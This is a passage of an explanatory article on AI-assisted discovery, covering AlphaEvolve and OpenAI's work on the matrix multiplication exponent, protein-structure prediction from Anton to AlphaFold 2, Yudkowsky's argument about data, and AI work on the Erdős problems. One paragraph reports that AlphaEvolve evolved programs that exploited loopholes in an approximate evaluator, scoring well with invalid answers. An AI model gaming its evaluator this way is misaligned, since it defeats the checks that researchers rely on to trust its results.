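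One of the programs AlphaEvolve evolved found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers as weights. Across 54 combinations of matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known count in 38 cases, improved on it in 14 and fell short in 2.

Abraham Waksman had needed only 46 multiplications in 1970, as the website Mentat points out, although some press reports called 48 the first improvement since 1969. Waksman's method assumes that xy = yx, which holds for numbers but not for matrices, so a program cannot apply it to blocks. AlphaEvolve's method works on blocks, so it can lower an exponent. In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic removed the need for complex numbers with a 48-multiplication method that works in any number system that allows division by two.

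Other researchers obtained comparable results without a language model. In early 2025 Jakob Moosbauer and Michael Poole cut the number of multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices from 97 to 93 by searching only among methods with a certain symmetry, which greatly reduces the number of candidates. AlphaEvolve matched their result.

### Stronger models or more attempts

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time, on matrix multiplication and on a sphere-packing problem. Results got worse when they used only the small language model, when they left background information out of the prompt, and when they replaced the evolutionary cycle with having the model modify the same starting program each time. FunSearch, an earlier system, needed millions of samples from its language model and did not benefit from a larger one. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands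 and benefited from stronger models, though it also worked on longer programs and had more time to evaluate them.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (November 2025). It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on it in several. On a problem about the overlap of a function with shifted copies of itself, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but each call cost so much less that many cheap runs were the most economical way to beat the published bound, at a total of a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs using only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in weaker ones, perhaps because the weaker models produced different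 ideas.

AlphaEvolve also produced programs that exploited loopholes in the evaluator. When an evaluator checked a condition only approximately, these programs scored well with invalid answers, and the mathematicians had to rewrite the evaluator. They report that performance depended heavily on the evaluator's design and on the advice in the prompt.

In some trials, the researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a program that would produce a good construction at any size, and scored it on several sizes. One problem was the finite field Kakeya problem, which is to find the smallest set containing a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general pattern, a second AI system proved that it works, and a third wrote the proof in Lean. Searching small cases can lead to a general theorem if the solutions share a pattern that a person or program can recognise.

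### How far 48 multiplications can go

A method that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications has an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.792, by the rule log r / log n. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, it uses 48⁵, or 254,803,968, multiplications, 10 percent fewer than Strassen's method. But Victor Pan had reached 2.795 by theory in 1978, with a method for 70 × 70 matrices, and theorists went below 2.79 the following year.

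| Method | Year | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplication | – | 3 |
| Strassen, 2 × 2 blocks | 1969 | 2.807 |
| Pan, 70 × 70 blocks | 1978 | 2.795 |
| AlphaEvolve, 4 × 4 blocks | 2025 | 2.792 |
| Coppersmith and Winograd | 1990 | 2.3755 |
| Best bound before October 2026 | 2026 | 2.371177 |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | 2.25 |

No search of 4 × 4 methods, however fast, could have matched the exponent that theorists had already proved. Markus Bläser proved in 1999 that any method of this kind for n × n matrices needs at least 5n²/2 − 3n multiplications. For n = 4 that is 28, which gives an exponent of log₄ 28, or about 2.404. The same bound rules out an exponent of 2.3713 for all blocks smaller than 8 × 8.

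Matching that exponent at 8 × 8 would require a method with at most 138 multiplications. Combining AlphaEvolve's method with Strassen's gives 336. A method with 138 would have about 26,000 weights and would have to satisfy 262,144 equations. Theorists avoided this obstacle by using identities that compute several products together, possibly with an arbitrarily small error, and by studying what happens when such identities are combined many times.

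Small methods have the advantage of being usable in practice. Strassen's is worth using on large matrices, whereas the methods behind the 2.37 bounds would save time only on matrices far larger than any computer can store. AlphaEvolve's own practical contribution to matrix multiplication was a better way to divide large multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. This left the number of multiplications unchanged, but it made the relevant code 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by about 1 percent.

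### A better exponent from polynomials

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is at most 2.25. The proof was one of 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It lowered the upper bound on ω by 0.121, compared with about 0.004 over the previous 36 years.

The manuscript, dated 2 October, starts from the multiplication of polynomials, which can be done with unusually few multiplications. Multiplying each coefficient of one 100-coefficient polynomial by each coefficient of another takes 10,000 multiplications. But the result has only 199 coefficients, and its values at 199 points are enough to determine them. A program can evaluate both polynomials at 199 points, multiply the values in pairs, and work out the coefficients using additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, which do not count toward the total. Multiplying a single number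 by a polynomial is the same task as multiplying it by a row of numbers, the simplest kind of matrix product. Amanov and colleagues explain that every matrix product can be assembled from such pieces.

The proof then needs a way to get several polynomial products from fewer multiplications. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives the most concrete version. Multiplying one polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂ and so on up to Pc₊₁ would normally take c + 1 multiplications. Pass instead multiplies A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where multiplying by z shifts every coefficient one place. If we shift the c results by the right amounts and add them, the middle terms cancel and leave AP₁ − zᶜAPc₊₁. If c is large enough, these two terms do not overlap, so we can read off AP₁ from the low positions and then recover the other products from the differences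 one after another.

This saves one multiplication, but each difference is one coefficient longer than the original polynomials, and the extra length cancels the saving. Pass, generalising a construction in OpenAI's manuscript, achieves a gain by putting part of another product in the empty positions between the two parts. Multiplying this added part by ε, an arbitrarily small number, keeps it from disturbing the other products, and a standard technique from 1980 removes ε at the end. With this addition, c multiplications yield c + 2 products.

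Repeating the step with more variables and swapping the roles of the inputs and the output turns this saving into one for matrices. For each c, Pass obtains every exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

| c | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

The 3 comes from the longer inputs and the 2 from the extra products. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the expression approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. With c = 10, the construction already beats the record that stood before October.

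OpenAI's 13-page proof reaches 9/4 without constructing a method for multiplying matrices. It uses the asymptotic spectrum, a theory Strassen developed in the 1980s, in which a family of numerical measures determines how efficiently one multiplication task can be turned into another when both are repeated many times. The proof combines this theory with new polynomial identities to bound all of these measures at once. Amanov and colleagues credit it with new ideas.

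There is strong evidence that the bound is correct. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the October release, lists the result as having a Lean proof for matrices of complex numbers. Amanov and colleagues, at the University of Amsterdam, published their own version on 22 October and extended it to every field, meaning every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Pass published a constructive proof on 30 October. On 9 November, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues gave another proof for every field in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026), replacing the spectrum with a different tool. These are preprints, but their authors had to work through the argument to change it.

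None of this makes matrix multiplication faster in practice. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because the constant factors in its running time are enormous. If its constant were a trillion times Strassen's, for instance, it would be faster only on matrices with more than 10²¹ rows.

Pass's final identity has the same form as Strassen's, with a fixed number of products for blocks of a fixed size, so a search like AlphaEvolve's could in principle have found it. But Bläser's bound implies that no such identity for blocks smaller than 34 × 34 can give an exponent of 2.25, and an identity for blocks of that size has nearly ten million weights. The polynomial argument doesn't require choosing the weights one by one, because its rule for building them works for every c.

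### The claim that 9/4 is exact

Amanov and colleagues also proved that the ingredients of the October proof, combined by the usual rules, cannot give an exponent below 9/4. They did not rule out a lower exponent from other ingredients. Many computer scientists expected ω to be 2, but according to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), opinions on the matter rested on a sense of how the world should be.

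On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a 111-page manuscript claiming that ω is exactly 9/4. An unnamed internal model wrote it, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц*, 2026). The manuscript states that any arithmetic procedure for multiplying n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, that minimum is about 3 million.

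A search for better methods could not establish this result, because the result covers every possible method at every size. The model's argument uses a different task, checking several independent lists for repeated entries. According to the argument, if matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, the circuits for this task could be made smaller than a size already proved necessary. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* reports that the proof also relies on a companion paper about the geometry of Strassen's spectrum.

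OpenAI published a Lean proof alongside the manuscript, but it covers only procedures without division. This restriction may not matter for the exponent, because Strassen showed that any algebraic method for multiplying matrices can be converted into a product-counting one with the same exponent, as *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* explains. However, the Lean proof does not cover the manuscript's exact count for procedures with division.

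When iXBT reported the claim on 25 November, nobody had announced an independent review, and OpenAI described its manuscripts as research material that still needed checking. It had withdrawn three other manuscripts in October because of a sign error (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026), although thezvi (2026) notes that those three came from a group without Lean proofs. The lower bound therefore has much less independent support than the upper bound, which three groups had proved again within five weeks.

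If the claim holds, it settles how the number of operations grows for very large matrices, but it gives only weak bounds for small ones. For 4 × 4 matrices, it implies only that at least 12 multiplications or divisions are necessary. Bläser's older lower bound is already 28 for methods that work on blocks, and the best known method of that kind uses 48.

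## Protein structure: faster simulation against evolutionary data

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. It folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read a protein's sequence of amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring its shape usually takes months or years. They have billions of sequences but the shapes of only about 100,000 different proteins. Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence was an open problem for more than 50 years. Some researchers tried simulating the folding on faster and faster computers, and others tried comparing the sequences of related proteins.

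### Levinthal's argument

The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal (1969) counted 450 adjustable angles in a protein of 150 amino acids and estimated that such a chain has about 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes. Even a much cruder count gives too many shapes to search. A protein of 100 amino acids, with two angles per amino acid and three possible positions per angle, has 3²⁰⁰ shapes, or about 2.7 × 10⁹⁵. A computer that tested a trillion shapes a second would need about 10⁷⁶ years to test them all.

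Yet most small proteins fold within a fraction of a second. Levinthal also pointed out that if chemists unfold a protein and put it back in ordinary salty water, it returns to its original shape. So, at least for such proteins, the sequence and the laws of physics are enough to determine the shape. Levinthal suggested that parts of the chain quickly form local structures, which guide the folding of the rest.

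*Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) uses a simple model to show that a small energy penalty for wrong local positions shortens the search to a realistic time. The penalty need only be a few times kT, the typical energy of random thermal motion at temperature T. If it is 3 kT, each wrong position is about 20 times less common than the right one, so each angle is right 91 percent of the time instead of 33 percent. If the 200 angles are independent and the chain takes up a new shape every nanosecond (a billionth of a second), all 200 will be right at once about every 0.2 seconds. As in the search with 20 steps, modest improvements in each choice multiply into a very large improvement overall.

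### Simulating every atom

A program can try to simulate how a protein folds instead of searching for the folded structure. In a molecular dynamics simulation, the program starts with the positions of all the atoms in a protein and the water around it. It calculates the force on each atom using a force field, a set of formulas for how atoms attract and repel one another. Then it moves every atom slightly and repeats the calculation. Each step covers only about two femtoseconds (millionths of a nanosecond) because atoms vibrate too quickly for longer steps to be accurate.

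Before 2010, the longest published simulation of this kind covered 10 microseconds and took more than three months on a supercomputer, according to Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues (2010), in *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins*. At that pace, longer simulations would have been impractical:

| Simulated time | Steps | Time on the supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 5 billion | 3 months |
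| 1 millisecond | 500 billion | 25 years |
| 1 second | 500 trillion | 25,000 years |

The steps have to run in sequence, so extra machines can only help by splitting up the atoms within each step. David Shaw's company, D. E. Shaw Research, therefore built Anton, a computer with custom hardware for these simulations. In 2010 his group reported a simulation of a full millisecond, 100 times the previous record.

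The group also simulated the folding of FiP35, a small protein that folds in about 14 microseconds in the laboratory. In two simulations of 100 microseconds each, it folded eight times and unfolded seven times, taking about 10 microseconds on average to fold. An earlier simulation by other researchers ran for 10 microseconds without reaching the right shape. Researchers later attributed the failure to the force field, so a longer run might have failed too. Shaw and colleagues used a corrected force field.

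A year later, Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues (*How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, 2011) simulated 12 proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids on Anton. Each simulation covered between 100 microseconds and a millisecond. Together they covered about 8 milliseconds and included more than 400 folding or unfolding events. For 8 of the 12 proteins, the most typical folded shape was within 2 ångströms of the measured one on average. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, slightly less than the width of a carbon atom.) One protein from the original selection was unstable in the simulation, so the researchers replaced it with a relative.

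This was strong evidence that physics alone can produce the right shape, but it was an easier test than predicting unknown structures, because the researchers chose small proteins known to fold fast and could compare the results with known shapes. Many proteins are several times longer and fold much more slowly. A protein that takes a second to fold would need a simulation 1,000 times as long as Anton's longest, with more atoms in every step.

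Folding@home instead sought speed by running many separate simulations on volunteers' home computers. Pande and colleagues chose this approach because they wanted to use tens of thousands of processors with slow connections between them. A protein starts to fold at a largely random moment. If folding takes 10 microseconds on average, a simulation of 0.1 microseconds has about a 1 percent chance of catching it, and 10,000 such simulations should catch it about 100 times. But each simulation still has to be long enough to cover the folding itself once it begins, and a process with several slow stages in a row is harder to catch this way. In 2011 the project modeled the folding of a protein with 80 residues (amino acids in the chain), about as large as the largest on Anton. *Atomistic folding simulations of the five-helix bundle protein λ(6−85)* (2011), which describes this work, acknowledges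 that simulations generally fell short of biological timescales by orders of magnitude.

Speed also cannot correct a mistake in the force field. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* explains that the folded shape of many proteins is only slightly more stable than the unfolded chain, so a small error in the force field's formulas can make the wrong shape the most stable one. Running the simulation longer then makes it more likely to settle on the wrong shape. However, a fast computer can help researchers find these errors by letting them run long simulations with several force fields and compare the results with experiments.

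### Positions that change together

The other approach uses evolutionary data. Related proteins in different species descend from a common ancestor and usually keep nearly the same shape, even after many of their amino acids have changed. Suppose a large amino acid at position 12 touches a small one at position 57 inside the folded protein. If a mutation replaces the small one with a large one, the two no longer fit, and the protein may stop working. A second mutation that puts a smaller amino acid at position 12 can repair the protein. So over millions of years, the two positions tend to change together.

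A program can therefore search sequence databases for relatives of a protein, line them up so that matching positions are in the same column, and look for pairs of columns that vary together. The positions in such a pair are probably in contact in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

The signal is hard to extract. A protein of 150 amino acids has 11,175 pairs of positions, and each pair can hold 400 combinations of amino acids, so a few related sequences reveal very little. Close relatives also share many amino acids because they separated recently. If position 12 touches 57 and 57 touches 90, then 12 and 90 may vary together without touching. Researchers needed both many sequences and statistical methods that could separate direct contacts from these indirect effects.

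### From a few contacts to one shape

A small number of correct contacts is enough to determine a protein's overall fold. *ConEVA*, a paper on software for assessing contact predictions, cites a 2014 finding that one contact for every 12 amino acids is sufficient. For a protein of 150 amino acids, this is 12 or 13 contacts out of 11,175 possible pairs. It also cites *Defining an Essence of Structure Determining Residue Contacts in Proteins* (Sathyapriya, Duarte and colleagues, 2009), which tested a method on 12 proteins and found that as little as 8 percent of a protein's contacts can determine its shape.

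A small number of contacts is enough because each one restricts many other positions. If positions 12 and 57 touch, then 13 and 56 must also be close together, and the chain between them must form a loop. A second contact, between a position inside that loop and another part of the protein, brings that part close to the loop. The chain cannot stretch or pass through itself, which rules out most of the remaining arrangements. Similarly, colouring one number in the Pythagorean triples problem could force the colours of many others.

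These results depend on the known contacts being correct, but predicted contacts include mistakes. *CONFOLD2* (Adhikari and Cheng, 2018) therefore builds models from different subsets of the predicted contacts. The program penalises a model for missing a contact but does not reject it. It then groups similar models and selects five. On 150 proteins, the average score was 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match and a score above 0.5 usually means that the overall fold is right. Contacts could thus give a protein's rough shape, but not the position of each atom.

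Contacts can also guide a simulation. *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science* describes how Ken Dill's group added partly reliable contacts, deduced from the sequence, to the forces in a molecular dynamics simulation, which let them predict the shapes of small proteins accurately in CASP, a test of prediction methods held every two years. CASP uses proteins whose shapes experimenters have recently measured but not yet published, so nobody can look them up.

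DeepMind entered the first version of AlphaFold in CASP in 2018, and it also relied on positions that change together. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that AlphaFold scored 52.8 on proteins without a known structure to copy from, while the next group scored 36.6. Each group's score is the sum of how far it was above the average on each protein.

### How AlphaFold 2 learned to combine them

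Earlier programs usually predicted distances or contacts first and then used a separate program to build a shape. AlphaFold 2 combines these stages in one neural network, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe. (John Jumper had earlier worked on the Anton simulations and was an author of the 2010 paper.)

The network keeps one table of related sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. In each of 48 rounds, it uses patterns in the sequences to update the pairs, and information about the pairs to reinterpret the sequences. It also updates each pair using the pairs that link both positions to a third, because if position 12 is close to 57 and 57 is close to 90, then 12 and 90 cannot be far apart. The network can revise an early guess that conflicts with other evidence, instead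 of relying on a fixed list of contacts.

A second part of the network converts the tables into a shape. It starts with every amino acid at the same point and moves and rotates each one separately, even if this temporarily breaks the chain. It can therefore correct one section of the protein without moving everything attached to it. The network then feeds the result back into its first part and repeats the process several times.

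Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on measured protein structures released by April 2018, adjusting the network to reduce the error between each predicted shape and the measured one. They also hid some amino acids in the related sequences and trained the network to fill them in, so it learned which positions vary together without being given a formula. A trained version then predicted shapes for about 350,000 other sequences. The researchers kept the predictions with the highest confidence and trained a new version from scratch on those and the measured structures.

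One training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips, or about 34,000 core-hours. The Pythagorean triples computation used a similar number of core-hours, but each of Google's cores can do far more arithmetic. The trained network takes about a minute on one graphics chip to predict the shape of a protein with 384 amino acids, not counting the database search.

In CASP14, the 2020 round of CASP, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms across 87 protein domains (parts of proteins that fold separately), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5 percent of each domain. For all atoms, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. AlphaFold 2 remained accurate on a larger set of 3,144 protein chains released after its training data, none of which closely resembled a structure in that data. Its median error on these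 was 1.46 ångströms, measured over whole chains instead of single domains.

### Data, network design and computing

AlphaFold 2 could not have worked without data that other people had collected over decades. One of its databases, BFD, contained 2.2 billion protein sequences, many of them from DNA in soil and seawater, grouped into about 66 million families. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 sufficiently different relatives in the databases. Beyond about 100, more relatives helped only slightly. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network uses the relatives to find the rough shape and depends on them less for the details.

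They also ran the CASP14 proteins again with fewer databases. Removing BFD lowered the average accuracy by 0.4 points out of 100, removing MGnify, a similar database, lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins were hardly affected, but a few lost more than 20 points. The two databases overlapped, so either could usually supply enough relatives for the proteins that needed them.

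But several other teams at CASP14 also used BFD, and their errors were much larger, so the sequences alone do not explain AlphaFold 2's lead. The design of the network also mattered. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021) reports that a group outside DeepMind soon came close to the same accuracy by using related ideas. It also notes that methods that learn from known structures had outperformed those that model the folding process.

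Extra computing during prediction had mixed effects. At CASP14, the researchers ran part of the network several times with different random selections of related sequences. They later found that a single run was eight times faster and as accurate, or nearly so. But some proteins needed more steps within a run. The network found the shape of one bacterial protein in the first few steps, but kept rearranging a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19 through nearly all of them. Finally, AlphaFold 2 uses a conventional force field to remove physically impossible overlaps between atoms, which does not improve the predicted structure's measured accuracy.

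The main change in 2020 was a better way to infer protein structure from data, much of which already existed. More computing power made the training possible, but faster simulation of folding played no direct part.

### Yudkowsky's argument that intelligence needs little data

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, argues that people greatly underestimate how much an intelligent mind could learn from a little data. In his story, stars flicker in a pattern that encodes a series of pictures from another universe, arriving ten years apart. Humanity, with an average IQ of 140, works out much of that universe's physics from the first few pictures. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

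He accepts that one bit of data, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but he thinks that people come nowhere near this limit. To show how far the limit extends, he uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that requires infinite computing power. It considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives more weight to simpler ones.

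Protein folding supports part of his argument. By his rule, picking one of Levinthal's 10³⁰⁰ shapes requires at least about 1,000 bits. The sequences of thirty relatives of a protein with 150 amino acids contain up to 19,000 bits, though much of this is repetition. Since many proteins refold on their own, a solver with an accurate knowledge of physics and unlimited computing could work out the shape from the protein's own sequence. The relatives let a solver avoid that calculation, which nobody can carry out.

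The argument from limited information leaves out how much work it takes to use that information. AlphaFold 2 reached its accuracy by training on tens of thousands of measured structures, and it still does much worse on proteins with few relatives. A more intelligent solver might need less data, but we can't infer how much less from the AlphaFold results.

The story also does not separate intelligence from speed. Humanity gains access to the aliens' internet, reads their physics papers and solves their version of the protein folding problem "over a century or so". Half a billion years pass for the humans in three of the aliens' days, so the humans think about 60 billion times faster. Their century of work on protein folding takes about a twentieth of a second on the aliens' clock. By then, they also have the results of the aliens' experiments. The story is therefore weak evidence for what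 intelligence could do without extra time or data.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to the apple claim in 2023. Watching two apples fall side by side gives no sign that masses attract each other, because the pull between the apples is far too weak to see. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The simplest explanation of the video might be that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. After 2,000 frames, another one adds almost nothing new. To measure the attraction between objects, the physicist Henry Cavendish had to build equipment that shut out wind and other disturbances.

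titotal agrees that an AI could find the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the same observations, but not without the right experiments. This is a strong reply to the claim that a superintelligence could establish general relativity from a few frames. It is weaker against what Yudkowsky literally wrote, which is that the theory would be one hypothesis under consideration. A mind could invent the equations as pure mathematics, as people invented much of the geometry before Einstein needed it. It would then still need evidence to choose between them and simpler theories.

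One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay objected that Einstein's mind had developed through rich experience of the world. The humans in the story can interpret the pictures because they already know a lot about objects, space and mathematics. Similarly, AlphaFold 2 can predict a new protein's structure from its sequence and a few dozen relatives because it has already been trained on a large collection of other proteins. A solver that has learned from many earlier problems may need little data for a new one.

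Another commenter compared a solver that rules out half of the remaining hypotheses with each observation to one that rules out a quarter. Starting from a billion hypotheses, the first needs about 30 observations and the second about 72. In this simple case, the less efficient solver can catch up with 2.4 times as much data. Neither solver can decide between two theories without the one observation that distinguishes them.

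### Proteins without relatives, and proteins that move

AlphaFold 2 was also weak on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other proteins. A later version, AlphaFold2-Multimer, produced good models of many such complexes, according to *Improving deep learning protein monomer and complex structure prediction using DeepMSA2*. DeepMSA2 aims to improve predictions by searching larger collections of environmental DNA for a protein's relatives. This can help only if relatives survive, someone has collected their DNA, and earlier searches missed them. Some newer networks take only one sequence as input, but they were also trained on large sequence databases and tend to be less accurate on proteins unlike any in those databases. Simulation does not depend on sequence databases, because a force field applies to any chain.

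Simulation has another advantage for the many proteins that work by switching between several shapes. AlphaFold 2 normally predicts only one shape, the one experimenters would be most likely to find. In Anton's one-millisecond simulation, a small folded protein from cattle moved among a few distinct shapes. Switching between them was more than 1,000 times slower than the small movements within each, so a short simulation could easily have missed it.

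Predicting these movements was still an open problem in 2025, and the most promising work combined the two approaches. That year a Microsoft group published BioEmu, a neural network that generates many possible shapes of a protein in roughly the proportions in which they should occur. Its training data included structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, laboratory measurements of protein stability, and more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, about 25 times the total simulated in the 2011 Anton study. It can produce thousands of shapes an hour on one graphics chip. Faster simulation helped by supplying data that experiments could not easily provide, although errors in the force field could carry over into the network. The published version handled only single protein chains at one temperature, without cell membranes or drug molecules.

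## The Erdős problems: finding and joining published results

Much of the data behind AlphaFold 2 existed for years before anyone could use it. Published research can also contain answers that nobody has used. If one paper shows that A affects B and another shows that B affects C, together they suggest that A affects C, but somebody has to notice both papers.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

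In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found such a link by comparing two sets of medical papers that did not cite each other. One set was about Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes. A few reported that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. The other set reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible, but never mentioned Raynaud's. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with the syndrome. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about software for this kind of search, calls the connection therapeutically useful.

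Swanson was not a physician. He called such results "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* lists other links he found, including one between magnesium and migraine.

Nobody could find these links by comparing every paper with every other. A million papers make about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and a person who spent a minute on each pair would need about 950,000 years. A machine that took a millisecond per pair would finish in about 16 years. But if an answer depends on three papers, there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ combinations to check, and the same machine would need about 5 million years.

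Swanson avoided most of this work by starting from one disease and looking for its features in another set of papers. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, he did this by hand, from the titles. Later programs that tried to automate the search found too many links. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's by the number of shared connections, and fish oil came 1,025th. It came 1,512th with a more elaborate statistical measure.

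*Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes a better-guided search that used only papers from before 1986 and a program trained to discard unhelpful linking concepts. The program and a filter for the type of concept cut the number of linking concepts from 1,852 to 47. Fish oil rose from 141st to 80th under one ranking rule and from 128th to 45th under another. A researcher would still have had dozens of other ideas to consider and would have needed a clinical trial to test each. In mathematics, a solver can check a promising combination by trying to complete the proof.

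### A database of open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters, often with a cash prize for the first solution. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to track them. On 3 August 2026 it listed 565 solved and 652 open problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

"Open" on this site means that nobody involved has found a published solution, though one may exist. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney told Scientific American that in October 2025 he noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to be open. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, found a published solution, and it did the same for other problems. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had actually found ten solutions that were already in print. Bloom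 called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

The searches were still useful. Some of the papers never mentioned Erdős, so a search for his name would have missed them. Google's Gemini, for example, found a passing remark in a 1981 paper that had settled problem 1089 without the author realising it.

The mathematician Terence Tao then set up a public record of AI contributions that separates solutions found in the literature, new proofs and partial results. An entry can move between groups when someone finds an older paper. On 25 December 2025 Kevin Barreto, working with Liam Price, announced an AI solution to problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published an answer in 1977. Barreto and Price then used GPT-5.2 Pro on problem 728, and by 4 January they had a proof that nobody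 has found in earlier work. Tao called it a milestone, but noted that people had proved similar results by similar methods.

In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had run Gemini on 700 problems listed as open. Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so about 70 percent of the answers were already in the literature. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, AI attempts recorded in a database succeeded only 1 to 2 percent of the time, mostly on easier problems. Tao warned that people rarely publish failures.

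By 10 September 2026, 47.2 percent of the Erdős problems had a solution, up from 35.5 percent when the personal website *Erdős problems in the AI era* began counting. This includes solutions by people working without AI and old solutions that someone rediscovered. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of 68 especially difficult problems as solved by 29 October.

A much larger count comes from Left to Solve, a site launched by a French student in November, where volunteers lend their AI agents to work on open problems from many sources. By 30 November the site had reported 2,616 solutions checked in Lean, according to *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* in Tom's Guide. Many of the solutions concern entries in an encyclopedia of number sequences. Some are known results or proofs of mistranslated questions, which the site puts in separate categories,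 as Tao's record does.

### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős found many more by choosing a longer distance in the grid and then shrinking the whole grid until that distance was 1. Two grid points are √m apart if one is a steps across and b steps up from the other, where a² + b² = m. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each point far enough from the edge has 16 neighbours at a distance of √65. Multiplying m by another prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of neighbours:

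| m | Distance √m | Neighbours of each point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 8 |
| 5 × 13 = 65 | 8.1 | 16 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 | 33 | 32 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 = 32,045 | 179 | 64 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 × 37 = 1,185,665 | 1,089 | 128 |

Each doubling uses a larger prime and multiplies the number of grid points needed by about that prime. The number of neighbours therefore keeps growing, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. The total number of pairs is n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c, so the exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, and offered $500 for a proof or disproof. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the number of pairs grows no faster than n^(4/3).

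On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof gives arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

### From a grid to larger number systems

We can write a grid point as a Gaussian integer, which is a number a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The primes in the table are those that split into two factors in this system, as in 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Choosing one of the two factors for each of three primes gives 2³ = 8 combinations. Each combination gives four points, related by quarter turns around the centre, so there are 32 neighbours at m = 1,105.

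Erdős used more primes within this number system, while OpenAI's model used a fixed set of primes in larger and larger number systems, called number fields. A number field extends the fractions by adding the solutions of an equation, and its degree measures how much it adds. Adding i gives a field of degree 2. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single prime splits into f pairs of factors, which gives 2ᶠ ways to choose one factor from each pair, and f can increase without requiring a larger prime.

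Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, gave a shorter proof that needs only one such prime, an idea of the mathematician Will Sawin. It works roughly as follows:

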